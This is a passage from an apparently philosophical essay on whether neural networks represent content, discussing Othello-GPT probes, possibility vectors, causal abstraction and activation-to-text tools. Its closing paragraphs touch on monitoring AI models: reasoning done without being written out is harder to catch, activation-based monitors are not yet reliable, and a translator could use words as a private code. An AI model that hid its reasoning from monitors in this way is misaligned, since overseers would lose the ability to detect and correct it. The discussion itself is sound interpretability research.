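Nanda and colleagues also found that the network doesn't always rely on a complete board to choose its moves. From about halfway through a game, it sometimes had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, and more often towards the end. Simpler cues may be enough when few empty squares are left. Editing the board in the second half of a game still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network may use several methods at once. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites such brittle shortcuts as a case where a network's model of its world explains only part of its behaviour.

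*From States to Dynamics* (2026) cites a blog post titled "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics". According to the post, the network works out the board from many local rules, each suited to certain patterns of moves, and has no general procedure for flipping discs. Its states could still be about the board, just as a shopkeeper who adds up a bill by rules of thumb still has a belief about the total. But someone who knows the rules of thumb can better predict which bills the shopkeeper will get wrong.

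Probe accuracy can also mislead, because much of the board is easy to guess without following the flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with summaries of the moves that ignore flips. The fullest summary gives the board as it would be if no disc ever changed colour. On this comparison, the evidence that the network tracks the board is strongest for "mine" and "yours". Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that the models learned similar features of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports earlier evidence that even a network with one layer and one attention head encodes the board, though less strongly than deeper ones.

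| What someone knows about Othello-GPT | What they can predict | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its training data and objective | It will usually make legal moves in ordinary games | What happens if researchers edit one square |
| Its weights and activations | The exact probability of any move, before or after any edit | What different edits have in common, unless they look for a simpler description |
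| Which states represent which squares | Its moves after an edit, even on boards that no game can reach | Shortcuts late in the game, and positions where local rules fail |

Claims about content don't support every prediction that people have drawn from these experiments. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the experiments as evidence that language models build world models, and linked this to a qualified claim about understanding. Wu accepts that the network uses a representation of the board, but argues that calling it a "world model" does not show that the network has further abilities, such as learning a model of something else.

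### Telling the impossible from the unlikely

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use three tests for whether a state R represents a property P in some task:

- Information: R carries information about P.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: R can misrepresent P.

Yetman's conditions cover information and use, but not error. Othello-GPT does well on tests for all three. Probes show that its internal states carry information about the board, edits to those states show that the model uses the information, and a state could be in error by having the value for "mine" when the disc on that square is the opponent's. The tests are harder to apply to a model trained on ordinary text, because there is no rule book to compare its states with.

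Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how models distinguish kinds of events. Cooling a drink with snow is improbable, cooling it with fire is impossible, and cooling it with yesterday is nonsense. The researchers collected pairs of sentences that differed in this way, and recorded the activations r₊ and r₋ at the full stop of each sentence. They then calculated the average difference,

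v = mean(r₊ − r₋).

To classify a new pair, they multiplied each sentence's activations by the corresponding numbers in v and added the products. They assigned the sentence with the higher total to the category of r₊.

They built these vectors from examples that break the laws of physics, but also tested them on other kinds of examples, such as someone being born with two wings. For models with at least two billion weights, the vectors classified sentences at least as well as the probabilities the models gave those sentences, and sometimes much better. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) gives an accuracy of roughly 85% even for telling improbable events from impossible ones, where guessing would give 50%.

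A model's output can fail to show this information. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found that under some conditions every model they tested did worse than chance at giving impossible sentences lower probabilities than unlikely ones. For example, a model could give "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than a merely unlikely sentence. Someone who looked only at these probabilities might conclude that the models couldn't distinguish impossible events from unlikely ones.

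The vectors also predicted people's judgements better than the sentence probabilities did. Lepori and colleagues fitted a formula to people's answers about which events are possible, using either the vectors or the sentence probabilities from Gemma-2-9B. For cleaning a cloud, the formula predicted that 9% of people would call it possible when it used the vectors, and 57% when it used the probabilities. The actual figure was 5%. This result doesn't settle the earlier choice between facts, approval and text, because the vectors could be about what can happen, what people think or what people write.

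An appendix to the 2025 version of *Is This Just Fantasy?* reports a preliminary test of whether the vectors affect what a model writes. Lepori and colleagues added a vector, multiplied by five, to the activations of two fairly small models while the models completed 30 sentences. One model normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with things like a spoon or a bottle of milk. With the vector for impossible events, its completions included a new song and a snake. The other model was harder to steer. With the vector for nonsense, its completions still had someone hitting a ball with a hammer, a bat or a club.

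On average, the unedited models gave lower probabilities to text produced with the impossible vector than with the improbable one, and the lowest to text produced with the nonsense vector. But the researchers compared the edited models only with unedited ones, not with models edited using random vectors of the same size, so part of the effect could come from disrupting the calculation. They also didn't check whether the edits change a model's answer about whether an event is possible. The evidence that the models contain this information is therefore good, but the evidence that they use it is much weaker.

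### Predicting a particular mistake

Geiger and colleagues use the theory of causal abstraction to make the link between high-level variables and activations precise. A simple model, with variables like "the disc on E6", is a causal abstraction of a network if editing the network and editing the simple model always have matching results. In symbols,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the simple model, and i is an edit to the network, such as a change to some activations. ω translates i into an edit to H's variables. Run gives all the values that result from an edit, and τ translates the network's values into values for H. Editing the network and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the edit first and then calculating the outcome in H.

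One of their examples is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject gets two pairs of items and should answer "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. A simple model of the task has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and a rule that outputs "yes" if the two variables are equal.

Suppose a small network codes a smiling face as 1 and a frowning face as 0. From the four faces x₁ to x₄, it calculates

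h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃),

and it answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄. The claim about content is that h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the second pair matches, with both at 0 if it does.

If all four faces are smiling, all four activations are 0 and the network correctly answers "yes". If only the last face is frowning, h₃ is 1. In a swap intervention, researchers copy h₃ and h₄ from the run with the frowning face into the run with four smiling faces. The claim about content implies that the network will treat the second pair as different and wrongly answer "no". It does, because h₁ + h₂ is still 0 but h₃ + h₄ is now 1. The table shows two more swaps.

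| First pair | Second pair | Second pair in the run that supplies h₃ and h₄ | Correct answer for the original faces | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, smile | Smile, smile | Smile, frown | Yes | No |
| Smile, smile | Smile, smile | Frown, frown | Yes | Yes |
| Smile, frown | Smile, smile | Smile, frown | No | Yes |

When the other run has two frowning faces, the swap changes nothing, which counts against the rival claim that h₃ and h₄ represent which faces are in the pair. In the last row, the swap turns a correct "no" into an incorrect "yes", so the swap doesn't simply push the network towards "no".

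Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the same task and couldn't match any set of its individual activations to the variables in the simple model. They succeeded when they looked at weighted sums of activations instead. The "mine" direction in Othello-GPT is also a weighted sum of this kind.

Such results would be worthless if researchers could translate activations in any way they liked. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under modest assumptions, every algorithm for a task would then be an abstraction of every network that performs it. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the network implements all these algorithms, but they think few of them explain much. A good explanation should also help to predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues,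 who used only linear translations and could predict how models would do on variants of a task. For example, a model might have to judge whether a price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira is between two numbers. This partly answers the hindsight version of the objection, because the researchers could make such predictions before seeing the model's answers.

### Whether the word "board" adds anything

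A sceptic can accept all these predictions but attribute them to the causal role of the states. If researchers replaced "the disc on E6 is mine" with "state 37 has value 2" and kept the rules that connect the states with moves, they would predict the same moves. "Board" would then be only a convenient label, much as Egan's view of content and Ramsey's view of relays suggest.

The board is also an awkward example of something in the world. The random games never took place on a physical board, and the list of moves completely determines each position, so it is hard to distinguish a state about the board from a state that summarises the moves. Boards that no game can reach separate the two to some extent, because there is no legal list of moves for the state to summarise. But the sceptic can still say that the network has 64 states and a rule that applies to any combination of their values.

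That rule explains which moves the network makes, but not why they are *legal*. Legality depends on the position in the game, so the explanation has to include the fact that the network's states usually match that position. A sceptic could add that state 37 usually has value 2 when the disc on E6 belongs to the player whose turn it is. But that explanation also relies on the match between the network's states and the board, and differs from one about content only in avoiding the word "represents".

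Defenders reply that the word matters because it lets us describe errors. Suppose the network makes an illegal move. If state 37 had the value for "mine" when the disc was the opponent's, and the move would have been legal had the disc been "mine", the fault was in the state. If the state was right, the fault was in the later step from the board to the moves. A description of causal roles can record that the state did not match the disc, but calling the mismatch a mistake presupposes that the state was supposed to match.

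Geiger and colleagues acknowledge how hard it is to justify that presupposition. Suppose a network follows the simple model for pairs of faces except on one input, where it treats two different faces as the same. A more complicated model, with the exception built into one of its variables, will fit the network perfectly. On that model, the network's internal state is correct even for the exception. Joan's mistake about the fox disappeared in the same way, once the content of the belief became "a cat or a small fox".

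They suggest preferring the simpler model because it may predict better overall, or because the larger system may treat the exception as an error and tend to correct it. If the system does correct it, the choice of content has a testable consequence, since further training should remove the exception and leave the other cases unchanged. The defender is therefore right that error is relative to content. But a single wrong answer follows from the value of the state whichever model one prefers, and content adds to the prediction only over a longer period or a wider range of inputs.

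### Whether prediction needs a theory of grounding

Li and colleagues could predict Othello-GPT's moves without a theory of what makes its internal states represent the board. They needed to know only which activations corresponded to which squares and which moves the rules allow. The same predictions would succeed for an identical network that had formed by chance instead of through training, so their success is no evidence that content requires a history of selection.

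A theory of grounding would be more useful if researchers could use it to decide what to look for. The training objective rewarded legal Othello moves, and the rule for legal moves is the same for both players if they describe the discs as "mine" and "yours". So someone could have used the function-based account to predict, before training any probes, that the states would track whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour. But Li and colleagues looked for colours, and Nanda and colleagues describe the "mine" and "yours" encoding as sensible only "in hindsight". An engineer who asked which encoding would be most efficient might also have predicted this one without mentioning functions.

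Facts about training sometimes match what a network's states are used for. Li and colleagues mapped how much each square contributed to a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, almost all the squares that mattered were ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as they would for an expert player. A function-based account fits this difference well, but so does the ordinary observation that experts think about more than legality.

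### From concepts to thoughts, and from activations to text

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should interpret AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a bridge is closed or wanting it to be open. People usually explain one another's behaviour this way. Finding that the concept "bridge" is active in a model reveals much less. If one model has the information that the bridge is closed and another is only writing a story in which it is closed, the same concepts may be active in both, but only the first should direct a driver to another route. Chalmers proposes that a central challenge for the field is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's relevant attitudes. He also considers theories of content as possible methods of interpretation, which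 would give those theories a practical use.

AI companies have begun to build tools that resemble parts of such a record. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to describe a model's activations in ordinary language without labelled examples. An autoencoder converts its input into another form, here text, and then tries to reconstruct the input from it. Accurate reconstruction would show that the text carries information about the activations. It wouldn't by itself show that the text means to a human reader what the activations represent, since the system could use words as a private code.

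In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic wants tools for examining a model's internal activity because newer models can do more of their problem-solving without writing out their reasoning, which may make reading it a less reliable way to notice misbehaviour. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

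These monitors are useful only if the translations help predict or explain what a model does. Suppose a translation reads "the user is a child", but the user is an adult. Either the tool has mistranslated the activations, or it has translated them correctly and they misrepresent the user's age. In the second case, the model will probably simplify its explanations and refuse some requests. Engineers could find out which error occurred by editing the activations and checking whether these behaviours change. To distinguish the two errors, they have to treat the activations as having their own content, which may differ from the translation or from the user's real age. They don't need to know whether the activations have that content because of the model's training, their present role or something else.
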